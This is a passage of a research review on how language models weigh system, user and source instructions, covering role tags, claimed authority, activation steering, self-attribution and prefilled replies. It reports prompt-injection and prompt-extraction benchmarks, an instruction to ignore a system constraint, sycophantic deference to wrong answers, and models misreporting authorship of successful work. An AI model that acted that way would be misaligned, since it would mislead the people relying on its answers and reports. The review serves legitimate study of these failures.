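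| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

The gap in numbering helped on three of the four sets, but adding swapped examples did at least as well on all four. Models trained with both did best, and accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by at most 2 percentage points. However, the gap always occurs where the role changes, so it adds another cue that varies with the tag. The model may have learned to treat whatever follows a gap as data. Placing the gap in the middle of the system message would show whether the tag has any influence of its own.

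These results come from small models with brief extra training. They show that models learn such shortcuts easily, but not that every commercial model relies on them.

### Role priority against claimed authority

If models respond weakly to the role tag, a source named in plain words might have more influence. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in English or in French. It put one requirement in the system message and the other in the user message with the task. It tested each requirement in both positions, so that a model's preference for English could not be mistaken for obedience to the system message.

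The six models followed a single requirement 80% to 91% of the time on the simple versions of these tasks. When requirements conflicted, they followed the system's requirement in only 6.8% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 47.0% (GPT-4o) of replies.

Geng and colleagues then put both requirements in one user message and attributed them to sources of unequal standing. The pairs were a CEO versus an intern, a paper in *Nature* versus a personal blog, and over 90% of surveyed professionals versus a single participant. The table shows how often three models followed the requirement from the source with higher standing.

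| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 61.5% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that models defer more readily to social authority than to the system role. Their figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a label with no effect would not score zero. Each requirement was the CEO's equally often, so even if the label had no effect, half of the replies that met either requirement would follow the CEO's. If 30% of replies met neither, the CEO's score would be 35%, which is about what Qwen's was. The share of replies that followed the intern is also needed to tell whether the CEO label affected Qwen at all. GPT-4o mini's figures for the social labels all exceed 50%, which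 a label with no effect could not produce.

The wording also differed within some pairs. The CEO and the intern both "require" something, so only the source differs. But the *Nature* paper "recommends" while the blog "suggests", and the professionals "reported doing this" while the single participant "proposed this instead". The strongest effect came from the pair whose sentences differed most.

Qwen's 10.1% for the system role is far below the score expected if the tag were meaningless, so it needs another explanation. Something in the arrangement must have favoured the user's requirement, which came last and was next to the task. Position had already changed how often models accepted an expert's claim in factual questions.

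### Role, position and message boundaries

To remove the effect of order, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, compared each conflict with a version in which both instructions stood in one user message. They used 41 pairs of instructions, such as replying in the data format JSON or in plain prose, and calculated

System Authority Delta = (rate at which the system instruction wins) − (rate at which the first instruction wins inside one user message)

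Gemma 4 31B had a delta of +0.45, and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, had +0.20. Two Llama models had deltas of −0.29 and −0.26, and Qwen 2.5 7B had −0.15. Gemma 3 27B's template merges the system text into the user's turn, so its delta should be close to zero if the measure works, and it was +0.02.

Some of the negative deltas may come from splitting the instructions into separate messages rather than from the system tag weakening an instruction, because the comparison changes both. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that the split alone affects which instruction wins. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, most of them with reasoning switched off and on, for 26 configurations. When two conflicting instructions shared one user message, the first won in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either.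 When they were in separate user messages, the first won in only 23% to 63%. An instruction moved from a shared user message to the system message therefore loses an advantage even if the model ignores the tag.

Laddha and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the instructions in separate messages. They sent the operator's policy either as a real system message (a developer message for gpt-oss) or as a user message with the same words, including the label "Operator policy for this deployment". The opposing instruction came from the user, a tool or a saved note.

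When the task was to call a tool or write a file and the policy came first, the real system message did worse than the labelled user message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The tag may not be the cause here either, because all three chat formats list the available tools in the system or developer message. The policy was therefore beside that list when it was in the system message and after it when it was in the user message. In formatting tasks, which offered no such tools, no configuration showed the drop.

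The clearest evidence that a role tag can matter comes from gpt-oss. When the policy came last, the models followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it was a developer message, but in only 54% to 63% if it was a labelled user message. OpenAI trained these models to rank developer messages above user messages, which would explain the gap. The Qwen models, by contrast, usually followed later instructions over a conflicting policy at the start, even when the policy had the system tag.

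The experiment included no closed models, and most of its instructions were artificial and one line long. The results are therefore more useful for deciding how to test current commercial systems than for judging how those systems behave.

### Crossing the tag with style

Models can also identify a message's role from its writing style instead of its tag, since system messages tend to read like rules and user messages like requests. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used a model's internals to measure which role it assigned to a text, and found that the role followed the text's style more than its tag. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that a more authoritative tone in the system message raised gpt-oss-20b's obedience by 27 points but hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's.

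The language of a message can help mark its role. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was 3.0 points. If role tags were a sufficient signal by themselves, a change of language would add little.

An experimenter can separate these influences with four controls.

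| Control | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Same text under each tag | The role tag | Wording, position and number of messages |
| Swapped positions | Which instruction comes first | Wording and tags |
| Neutral style | The tone, now equally plain in every message | Content, tags and positions |
| Crossed tag and style | Tag and tone, in all four combinations | Content and position |

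The crossed design is the most informative because it measures both effects on the same scale. For example, a model might obey an instruction worded like a policy 80% of the time with the system tag and 70% with the user tag. For a casual version, the rates might be 45% and 35%. The tag adds 10 percentage points and the style adds 35. A researcher who compared only the policy in the system message with the casual request in the user message would find a difference of 45 points and might attribute all of it to the role.

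The same design applies to the assistant's turn, where an apparent commitment to an earlier answer could come from the role tag, the answer's position or the model's own phrasing.

### Not noticing the role, or ignoring it

If an instruction has the same effect under every tag, the model may have failed to register the tag, or it may have registered the tag and given it no weight. Wang and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 have this ambiguity. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and an added sentence told it to ignore that constraint. The original model refused every request when the added sentence came from the user, and 74% when it came from the system, which is entitled to lift its own rule. After fine-tuning meant to teach the ranking of roles, the model refused 99.8% when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system.

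Wang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model matched a suspicious phrase and no longer used the role. But the refusal rates would be the same if the model still distinguished between roles and had learned to refuse such a phrase from any of them.

Models' replies seldom help to decide between these explanations. Laddha and colleagues used a keyword search on replies to two-way conflicts and found that at most 2.92% mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, but a model can notice a conflict without commenting on it. A model can also acknowledge a conflict and still not follow the system's requirement. In Geng and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged the conflict in 15.9% of its replies. Half of those replies followed only the user's requirement, and a fifth followed only the system's. When GPT-4o acknowledged a conflict, it almost never followed only the user's requirement,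 but half of those replies met neither requirement.

A better check is to ask the model something it can answer only from the tag, such as which of two equally plain instructions came from the system. The experimenter has to vary the order of the instructions so that position doesn't reveal the answer. Shapira and colleagues used a similar check when they tested whether models had understood who would read a reply. If the model answers correctly but still treats both instructions alike, it can read the tag but doesn't act on it. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may use the tag when following instructions without being able to report it.

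A model may also be unable to apply a ranking even when it can identify the roles. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority number and stated that the lower number wins. With reasoning on, the largest Qwen 3.5 model applied this rule in 95% of the replies that followed either instruction. Yet when an operator's policy at the start conflicted with later instructions, the same model followed the policy only 37% of the time. The model can apply a ranking stated in words, so its failure to prioritize the system message must have another cause. It may not have detected the role tag, or it may not have learned that the tag implies a ranking.

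## Evidence from activations and from the model's own account

When a model ignores a role tag, its reply doesn't show whether it failed to register the tag or gave it no weight, but its activations may. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and that later layers build on. With an open-weight model, researchers can read these numbers and change them to see whether the answer changes. An easier method is to ask the model what influenced it, but researchers then have to check whether its account is true.

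### Information that is present but may go unused

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text or the answer from a model's activations. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to tell whether a model had taken a name from the prompt or recalled it from its training. They first tested which names in a set of Wikipedia passages each model knew. They then deleted the known names, so that the model had to recall them, and left the unknown names in, so that it had to read them. The best probes scored up to 0.96 on macro-F1, a measure that gives both classes equal weight and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording differences explain part of the result but not most of it.

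The probes show that the activations contain information about where the name came from, but not that the model uses it. A probe might detect that the name is in the prompt, or that it is famous, and the model might produce its answer without using either fact.

Information can be readable from a model's activations but have little effect on its output. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) could easily decode from the activations how uncertain a model was about its next token. But when they pushed the activations towards the pattern associated with high or low uncertainty, the model's actual uncertainty hardly changed. To show that source information affects an answer, an experimenter therefore has to change the activations while keeping the prompt fixed.

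### Fitting a direction, removing it and patching

The activations for one token at one layer form a vector, h. To fit a direction, the experimenter runs the model on two versions of many questions, for example with and without a source's endorsement, and averages the vectors for each version. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the activation direction v. The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v.

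The simplest test adds a multiple of v to h while the model reads a prompt without the endorsement. If the direction causes deference, the answers should change as they do after a real endorsement. The opposite test removes the direction from a prompt that contains the endorsement:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

Setting α = 1 removes all of h's component along v, and α = 0.5 removes half of it. For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2. With α = 1, the formula subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from h and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The part of h at right angles to v is unchanged.

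Patching transfers activations, or an average difference between activations, from one kind of prompt to another. The model then processes the second prompt as if part of it had been different, though its text is unchanged. All three methods need a comparison with a random direction, because any large enough disturbance can change an answer.

### A verified source and a user with the same wrong answer

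Kumar and Chopra used these methods to compare deferring to a source with agreeing with a user. They gave eight models two-option trivia questions. The source cue was "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by the wrong option. The user cue endorsed the same option with "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is". The table gives the flip rate for the source cue and compares how much each cue raised the share of wrong answers.

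| Model | Flip rate, verified source | User's effect as a share of the source's |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 87.5% | 0.01 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 82.9% | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 82.8% | Similar effects |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65.4% | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.9% | 0.19 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44.9% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | User cue slightly reduced errors |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | Neither cue raised errors |

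Seven of the eight models gave up 45% to 88% of their correct answers after a single note. Gemini was the exception, although only about 77% of its replies could be scored automatically.

The two cues differ in more than the speaker. The user is only "pretty sure", while the source is verified. The source's note also comes before the question, and the user's remark comes after it. Later claims often have more influence, so the order probably doesn't explain the source's advantage, but the difference in confidence might.

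Kumar and Chopra also kept the wrong answer fixed and varied only the wording of the note. All five open-weight models flipped least often after "One source suggests the answer might be X" and most often after the verified source's note, though the wordings in between did not always fall in order. The presence of a note therefore can't be the whole explanation, but "might be" also expresses less certainty than "is". In Gemma, at least, the source's standing seems to matter far more than the tone. It gave wrong answers about 13% of the time after the hedged wording and 21% after an assertive one that named no verified source, but 66% after even a weak mention of a verified source.

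### What adding the direction does

To fit what they call an authority direction, Kumar and Chopra ran each question without a note (N), with the source endorsing the correct answer (C), and with the source endorsing the wrong one (W). If μ stands for the average activation in each version, the direction is

(μC − μN) + (μW − μN)

scaled to length 1. Including correct endorsements keeps the direction from simply representing wrong answers. But both differences compare a note with no note, so the direction also reflects the presence of an endorsement, as Kumar and Chopra acknowledge.

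Adding this direction to prompts without any note flipped 58.8% of correct answers in OLMo 3.1, 32.7% in gpt-oss-20b, 19.0% in OLMo 2 and 16.1% in Qwen 3.5. These figures are for the most effective layer and strength in each model, so they are probably somewhat too high. A direction fitted on shuffled labels had no effect, and a random direction changed the results by at most 1 to 2 percentage points.

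The placebo control replaced the endorsement with a plain factual statement of the same length in the same place. Kumar and Chopra fitted a new direction from prompts with this statement and added it in the same way. It flipped between 0.0% and 2.9% of answers, so extra tokens in that position do not by themselves produce a direction like the one fitted from the endorsement. But these figures do not measure how often a model changes its answer after reading the placebo statement, so the experiment cannot replace a test with a placebo cue in the prompt.

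The flips are also hard to interpret. A prompt without a note endorses neither option, so the model has no source to follow. With only two options, a direction that impaired the model's ability to identify the right answer would also produce flips. Removing directions from the model's activations on prompts that contain an endorsement gives better evidence about deference.

### Removing the source, user and assistant directions

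For the removal test, Kumar and Chopra fitted one direction from prompts in which the source endorsed a wrong answer and another from prompts in which the user did. To test whether deference is just a side effect of the assistant persona, they also fitted an assistant direction, the difference between a model's activations when it acts as an ordinary assistant and when it plays other characters. They then removed each direction from the model's activations on both kinds of prompt.

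The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often models gave the endorsed wrong answer. The first figure in each cell is for prompts with the source cue, and the second is for prompts with the user cue.

| Model | Source direction removed | User direction removed | Assistant direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −69.6 / −16.8 | −10.8 / −41.6 | 0.0 / −0.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −77.5 / +8.4 | −9.4 / −16.1 | +0.2 / +1.6 |
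| OLMo 3.1 32B | −64.3 / −37.2 | 0.0 / −33.8 | −0.7 / +2.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −65.9 / −46.5 | −2.3 / 0.0 | −70.1 / −6.5 |

In the first three models, removing each direction had more effect on the cue it came from than on the other cue. In gpt-oss-20b, removing the source direction made the model follow the user slightly *more*. Models follow the user less often to begin with, so a removal has less to reduce, but that can't explain an increase. If removing a direction merely made the model more accurate, it would have reduced both kinds of error.

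The separation is less complete in OLMo 3.1. Removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user by 37.2 points, about as much as removing the user direction did. Of the two directions in that model, only the user direction is specific to its target.

OLMo 2 failed the persona control, because removing its assistant direction reduced deference to the source as much as removing the source direction did. Kumar and Chopra therefore draw no causal conclusion from this model. In the other three models, removing the assistant direction had almost no effect. Kumar and Chopra also removed only the part of the source direction that does not overlap with the assistant direction, and deference still fell by more than 50 points in all four models.

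A further control tested emotional tone, since a note about a verified source sounds confident and positive. Kumar and Chopra used a word list to fit two directions, one for how pleasant a text is and one for how intense it is. Removing these two directions changed deference to the source by less than 1 point, while removing the part of the authority direction that did not overlap with them reduced deference by 35 to 72 points.

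### Nearly parallel directions with different effects

The source and user directions point almost the same way. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, lies between 0.90 and 0.995 depending on the model and layer, and is 0.995 in gpt-oss-20b. At that similarity, removing the user direction should leave only √(1 − 0.995²), or about a tenth, of the shift that the source cue causes in an activation. Yet removing the user direction reduced deference to the source by only 9.4 points, while removing the source direction reduced it by 77.5.

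Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large shared part represents the presence of an endorsement and that the small remainder carries the difference between source and user. They present this as an interpretation and did not test the two parts separately. Another possibility comes from the removal formula, which sets the component along v to zero, not to the value it would have without the cue. If activations already have large components along these directions in ordinary prompts, removing one direction can give quite different activations from removing the other, even when the two are nearly parallel.

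In OLMo 2, the reverse case, the source and assistant directions are nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.01), but removing either had almost the same effect on deference to the source. The cosine between two directions, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to what each one does.

Some evidence for a shared part comes from conversations in which a user repeats a false claim over five turns. Kumar and Chopra added the authority direction fitted on trivia and counted how often a model that had first rejected the claim later gave in. The rate rose from 39% to 91% in gpt-oss-20b and from 45% to 63% in Qwen 3.5, although the direction came from a source's endorsement rather than user pressure. But in a gpt-oss-20b conversation they quote, later replies fell into repetitive loops and never reached a coherent rejection. The automatic judge counts such replies as giving in, so part of the rise may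 reflect incoherent replies.

### A patch that changes the apparent speaker

Removing a direction can disturb more than the attribution, so Kumar and Chopra built a patch intended to change as little else as possible. They averaged activations over the tokens of the cue in 800 prompts of each kind. Let s be the average shift that the source cue produces relative to a prompt without a cue, and u the shift from the user cue. The part common to both is

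m = (s + u)/2

They removed the component of s − u along m, scaled the rest to a fixed size, and used it as the patch. Adding the patch to a prompt with the user cue should make the speaker look more like the source, and subtracting it from a prompt with the source cue should do the opposite.

They tested the patch on 512 other questions. For each question, the prompt first identified the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same wrong answer in the same words. The figures below show, in percentage points, how often the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

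| Model | Gap between source and user | Source patched towards user | User patched towards source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 20.1 | −11.0 | +11.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0 | −30.5 | +32.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 34.0 | −19.4 | +20.3 |

Patching the source towards the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap without changing the prompt. Two other wordings gave similar results. In Qwen 3.5, the gap ranged from 15.6 to 34.8 points depending on the wording, but the patch closed about 55% of it each time. Moving the cue from after the options to before the question changed the share closed by at most 1 point. In Qwen 3.5, patching random or shuffled stretches of text moved the results by about half a point at most.

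This is the best evidence that something specific to the attribution affects the answer, but Kumar and Chopra warn that the contrast may involve more than the speaker's identity. A verified expert source is presumably right more often than a user the prompt doesn't otherwise describe, so the patch may carry an estimate of reliability, the speaker's identity, or both. Fitting the patch on two speakers with the same declared accuracy would help separate these possibilities.

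Removing the authority direction made four of the five open-weight models less likely to adopt a source's wrong answer, but Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models could still benefit from a correct source.

### Directions that track a cue without controlling the answer

Gemma 4 followed the verified source in 62.9% of cases, but the authority direction barely controlled its answers. Removing the direction reduced wrong answers only from 58.7% to 55.8%. Adding it flipped 10.6% of answers in one run, but only 1.7% in a clean rerun. Activations still extended further along the direction as the wording became more authoritative, in perfect rank order. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the direction represents the presence and strength of an endorsement, but that a single direction at one layer can't capture what determines whether the model follows it.

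Joswin and colleagues had a similar failure with the medical ranks. For each question, they took the model's activations at the last token of the prompt and subtracted those without a hint from those with a physician's wrong hint. Adding this difference to the activations for the same question without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips in three models. Adding the average difference over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector.

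They conclude that the signal is specific to each question and that no general "trust more" direction exists. But the difference for one question at the last token probably includes the letter the model is about to give. Adding that difference back may supply the hinted answer, and averaging over questions with different hinted letters would cancel most of the letter's contribution. Kumar and Chopra patched the tokens of the cue, where information about the speaker may be easier to separate from the answer. The models and answer formats also differ, so the two results don't contradict each other.

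Joswin and colleagues also argue that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model's activations. They trained probes to read the correct letter from prompts without hints and applied them to prompts with hints. On questions where Gemma 2 9B flipped its answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 in the late layers, far below the 0.25 expected from guessing. But a late-layer probe trained on prompts that the model usually answers correctly may learn to read the letter the model is about to give instead of the correct letter. After a flip, it would read the hinted letter even if the activations still contained the correct answer in some other form.

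One of their examples suggests this. After a physician's wrong hint, Gemma 2 worked through a case of diabetic ketoacidosis correctly, including the low bicarbonate level, but then chose the hinted option, which listed a high level. The model had the medical knowledge, and the hint changed how it mapped that knowledge to an option.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that claims of expertise made little difference and that models "fail to represent authority internally". Grammatical person had a larger effect, with "I believe" leading to more agreement than "They believe". A user's claim of expertise may be a weaker cue than a rank attributed to a third party, which would explain why the study found no gradient where Joswin and colleagues found a steep one. Failing to find a representation of authority with one method also doesn't show that the model lacks one.

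### Predicting a choice and changing it

The signal that best predicts whether a model will follow a source can be a poor tool for changing which source it follows. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Attribution Blind Spot* for conflicts between a passage in the prompt and the model's memory. They picked questions for which they knew the model's answer without a passage, such as "Paris". One version of the passage supported Paris, and an edited version supported Rome. Only the edited version shows which source the model follows, because the other version agrees with the model's memory.

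For each question, they subtracted the activations in one version from those in the other. The size of the difference predicted Llama 3.1 8B's choice with an AUROC of 0.960 on 112 questions. They also fitted the direction along which the differences varied most. The signed projection of each difference onto this direction predicted the choice much less well, with an AUROC of 0.593. Size may do well partly because a change of answer is itself a large change in the activations. The gap in probability between the two answers, which is almost the same thing as the choice, had an AUROC of 0.992.

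The order was reversed for changing the choice. Adding the fitted direction in the middle or late layers moved Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B towards the passage or towards memory, as intended. It did so more selectively than equal-sized changes in random directions, changes to the length of the activation vector, or directions assigned to the wrong layers. In OLMo 2 7B, it flipped 215 of the 500 answers that initially came from memory. When the passage agreed with memory, the model still gave the shared answer 97.4% of the time.

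These experiments concern the content of a passage more than its label, since no author or publisher changed. They still bear on how to interpret a probe, because a signal that predicts deference with an AUROC of 0.96 may not cause it.

### Whether models can name what influenced them

People who use a model through a company's service can't inspect its activations, so they would be better served by an answer that states what it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested such statements by removing the information. They counted a user's suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four tries without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model didn't adopt the suggestion, or if it gave the same answer at least three times out of four without it. They didn't score cases in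 between.

The prompt asked models to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions the model named and the share of non-influential ones it left out. A model that always names the user, never does, or guesses scores 0.50.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of those that had made no difference, so it scored 0.53. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.66, naming 55% of the suggestions that had changed its answers and 23% of those that had not.

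Some of the labels are noisy because they rest on only four tries. If a model gives an answer 40% of the time without the suggestion, it has a 48% chance of giving that answer at most once in four tries, and the suggestion will then count as influential. The test is more reliable when the model nearly always or almost never gives the answer without the suggestion. Removing the suggestion also measures only changes in the answer, so a suggestion that made a model surer of an answer it would have given anyway counts as non-influential.

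Zhou and colleagues then trained models on their own responses, keeping the reasoning and the answer but rewriting the final line to match the removal test. This counterfactual training raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on the same statements assigned to random examples gave a score of only 0.50, so learning the format alone does not explain the improvement.

A model could achieve much of the improvement by naming the user as an influence whenever its answer matches the suggestion. This rule scores 0.76 to 0.89 because a model rarely adopts a wrong suggestion unless the suggestion influenced it. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the rule can do no better than chance. On those answers, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.77, which the rule can't explain.

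Training Qwen3 8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning did not improve the acknowledgement in its final answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50, which is chance level, in the answer, so someone reading only the answer would have learned nothing from the acknowledgement. The results also depended on which kinds of source the training covered. After training on user suggestions alone, the model's score for information from tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name the user or nobody. Training on four kinds of source raised that score to 0.84 and also improved the scores for two kinds that were not in the training data. The score for notes in the system prompt stayed at about 0.63.

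Zhou and colleagues claim that the model attributes its answers accurately, not that it introspects. A trained model could notice that a question is hard, infer that it would probably not have found the answer alone, and name the user as the source. An outsider who knew the model well could make the same inference from the question and the suggestion, without access to the model's internal state.

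### Disowning a prefilled word

Some experiments test whether a model can recognise a reply as its own. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then replaced the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Writing part of a model's reply for it is called prefilling. When he asked the model whether it had meant to say that word, it usually called the word an accident.

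Lindsey then added a vector for the concept "bread" to the activations on the original sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended, and in some cases invented a reason why bread had come to mind. To control for the disturbance itself, he also tried a vector for a different random word. Adding the "bread" vector after the prefilled word, on the question of whether the model had meant it, did not make the model more likely to accept it. Whether the model accepted the word therefore depended on its activations before the reply.

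Lindsey interprets this as the model consulting its earlier intention. But the vector also changes how the model represents the sentence. A model with no record of an intention could look back at the sentence and judge that "bread" fits it better than before. In a control, the model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the vector had not replaced the text, but it may have changed what the model associated with the text. Lindsey grants that models might rely on anything between the raw text and a fully formed intention. He also stresses that these abilities are unreliable and that Opus 4 and 4.1 showed them most strongly.

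No one has independently replicated the test with prefilled words and altered activations. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Vogel reproduced a different experiment of Lindsey's in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In that experiment, the model reports that someone has inserted a concept into its activations. The paper adds that models can notice such an insertion and still make up what the concept is.

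G. and Lindsey found that open models treat their own text differently without being asked about it. They had five chat models read one another's answers and measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was nearly absent in models with about two billion parameters and grew with model size. It was also absent in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. In OLMo 3 32B, it first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and at that stage only when the text was in the assistant's turn.

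G. and Lindsey call this recognition, but part of it may be familiarity. They found that a model becomes more certain when it reads unsurprising text, and its own text is usually unsurprising to it. Models could also say that someone had prefilled their reply, but this relied on a different mechanism that became active only just before the verdict, so a model can react to text it did not write without reporting it.

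Larger models show the same split in their behaviour. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used harmless preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, and prefilled text that argued for the opposite choice. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of inserted reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect how it was asked.

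Detecting an insertion and resisting it were nearly unrelated across models (correlation of 0.08). When the inserted text was the start of its answer, in 28% of cases Opus 4.5 disowned the text but still went along with it. When the text was a complete earlier reply, in 28% of cases the model returned to its own preference without disowning the text. An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to disown an insertion, while an unwelcome preference mainly made them more likely to resist it.

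This complicates the experiments that separate apparent from actual authorship by putting someone else's text in the assistant's turn. If the model doesn't accept the text as its own, the absence of consistency pressure shows little. Asking the model afterwards whether it wrote the text is a useful check, but its answers are also confounded. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful work than failed work, whoever had done it. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly everything, including most of its own successes. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for its verdict. Removing the tags substantially changed how often it claimed the text.

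## An experiment that separates the explanations

An experiment with only one of these controls cannot rule out the other explanations. For example, a placebo sentence shows how much mentioning an answer matters, but not whether the rest of the effect comes from the source's name or its reliability. Combining the controls lets an experimenter measure each part of the effect on the same questions and the same scale.

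Two recent studies come close to separating the explanations. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) put a sentence naming one option before multiple-choice questions. It used 40 templates that varied the speaker, the speaker's credibility and the strength of the claim, and tested 13 versions of open models from five families. A bare mention ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. But the templates described credibility in words, such as "who gets these things wrong almost every time", so Bayes' rule can't be used to calculate how large the response should have been.

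*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) described a source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, but didn't name it. The filler sentence ("This question was selected from an evaluation set") didn't mention an answer option, so the study couldn't measure the effect of mentioning one. Neither study varied the stated numerical accuracy of the same named sources.

### The six main conditions

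The combined experiment uses four-option questions, each presented in six conditions. In the source conditions, the cue is two sentences, one giving the endorsement and the other giving the record.

| Condition | Added text |
|---|---|
| No cue | None |
| Placebo | "One of the four options is labelled (C). This test draws on 1,000 similar questions, 700 of them from recent exams." |
| Invented source, chance | "The Tarrow Encyclopaedia gives the answer as (C). It was right on 250 of 1,000 similar questions and otherwise picked a wrong option at random." |
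| Invented source, 70% | The same, with 700 of 1,000 |
| Known source, chance | The same as for the invented source at chance, with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* |
| Known source, 70% | The same, with 700 of 1,000 |

The placebo names the option and contains similar numbers, but gives no information about which answer is right. Half of the placebo prompts use 250 instead of 700. Both sources are encyclopaedias, so a difference between them can't come from the general reputation of encyclopaedias. The record is long to limit the influence of the model's prior opinion. The errors are described because the Bayesian benchmark depends on that description.

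For each question, the experimenter picks the endorsed option at random from all four and keeps it the same in every condition, so that no source happens to endorse more tempting answers than another. The experimenter also rotates the options so that the endorsed one appears equally often as (A), (B), (C) and (D). The cue comes before the question for half of the questions and after the options for the other half. Every prompt starts a new conversation.

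Testing all five cues in every combination of two positions and two wordings would take 20 prompts per question, plus one without a cue. At 200 answers per prompt, 300 questions would take 1.26 million answers. Randomly assigning one position and one wording to each question would reduce this to 360,000. Yao and colleagues avoided sampling by reading the probability of each letter from the model, but this only measures answers given without reasoning first.

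### Arms for track records and earlier answers

A track-record arm replaces the stated accuracy with a log of 20 earlier questions, in which one invented source was right 14 times and another 5 times. Swapping the names and shuffling the records shows whether the model learned from the log which source to follow. Comparing this arm with the main conditions shows whether the model uses examples and stated accuracies in the same way.

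In a prior-commitment arm, the model answers before it sees the source cue. The next prompt shows that answer in the assistant's turn, hides it or attributes it to another model. Some prompts replace it with an answer that another model wrote. Each version needs its own control without the source cue, because the way the earlier answer is presented can affect how readily the model changes it. In Huang and Zhang's experiments on moral judgements, adding a written rationale to an inserted earlier answer made models less likely to change it even when the user did not push back. When each condition was compared with its own control, the rationale reduced the effect of a user's contrary opinion by only 3.1 percentage points on average. A shared control would have made the general reluctance to change look like resistance to the user.

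Results from this arm shouldn't be averaged with the main ones. In the post-trained models Yao and colleagues tested, "I think the answer is X" flipped 12% to 52% of initially correct answers when it appeared before the question, and 61% to 100% when the user sent it in reply to the model's answer.

### An invented example

The results below are invented. They are average log-odds shifts from the no-cue condition, and the last column shows how each shift would change the probability of choosing an option that the model otherwise chooses 25% of the time.

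| Condition | Shift | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.6 | 38% |
| Invented source, chance | 0.8 | 43% |
| Invented source, 70% | 1.9 | 69% |
| Known source, chance | 0.9 | 45% |
| Known source, 70% | 2.1 | 73% |

Subtracting one condition from another gives the components.

| Component | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generic part | 0.6 − 0 | 0.6 |
| Adding an uninformative invented source | 0.8 − 0.6 | 0.2 |
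| Response to reliability, invented source | 1.9 − 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Response to reliability, known source | 2.1 − 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Name effect at chance | 0.9 − 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Name effect at 70% | 2.1 − 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Interaction | 1.2 − 1.1 | 0.1 |

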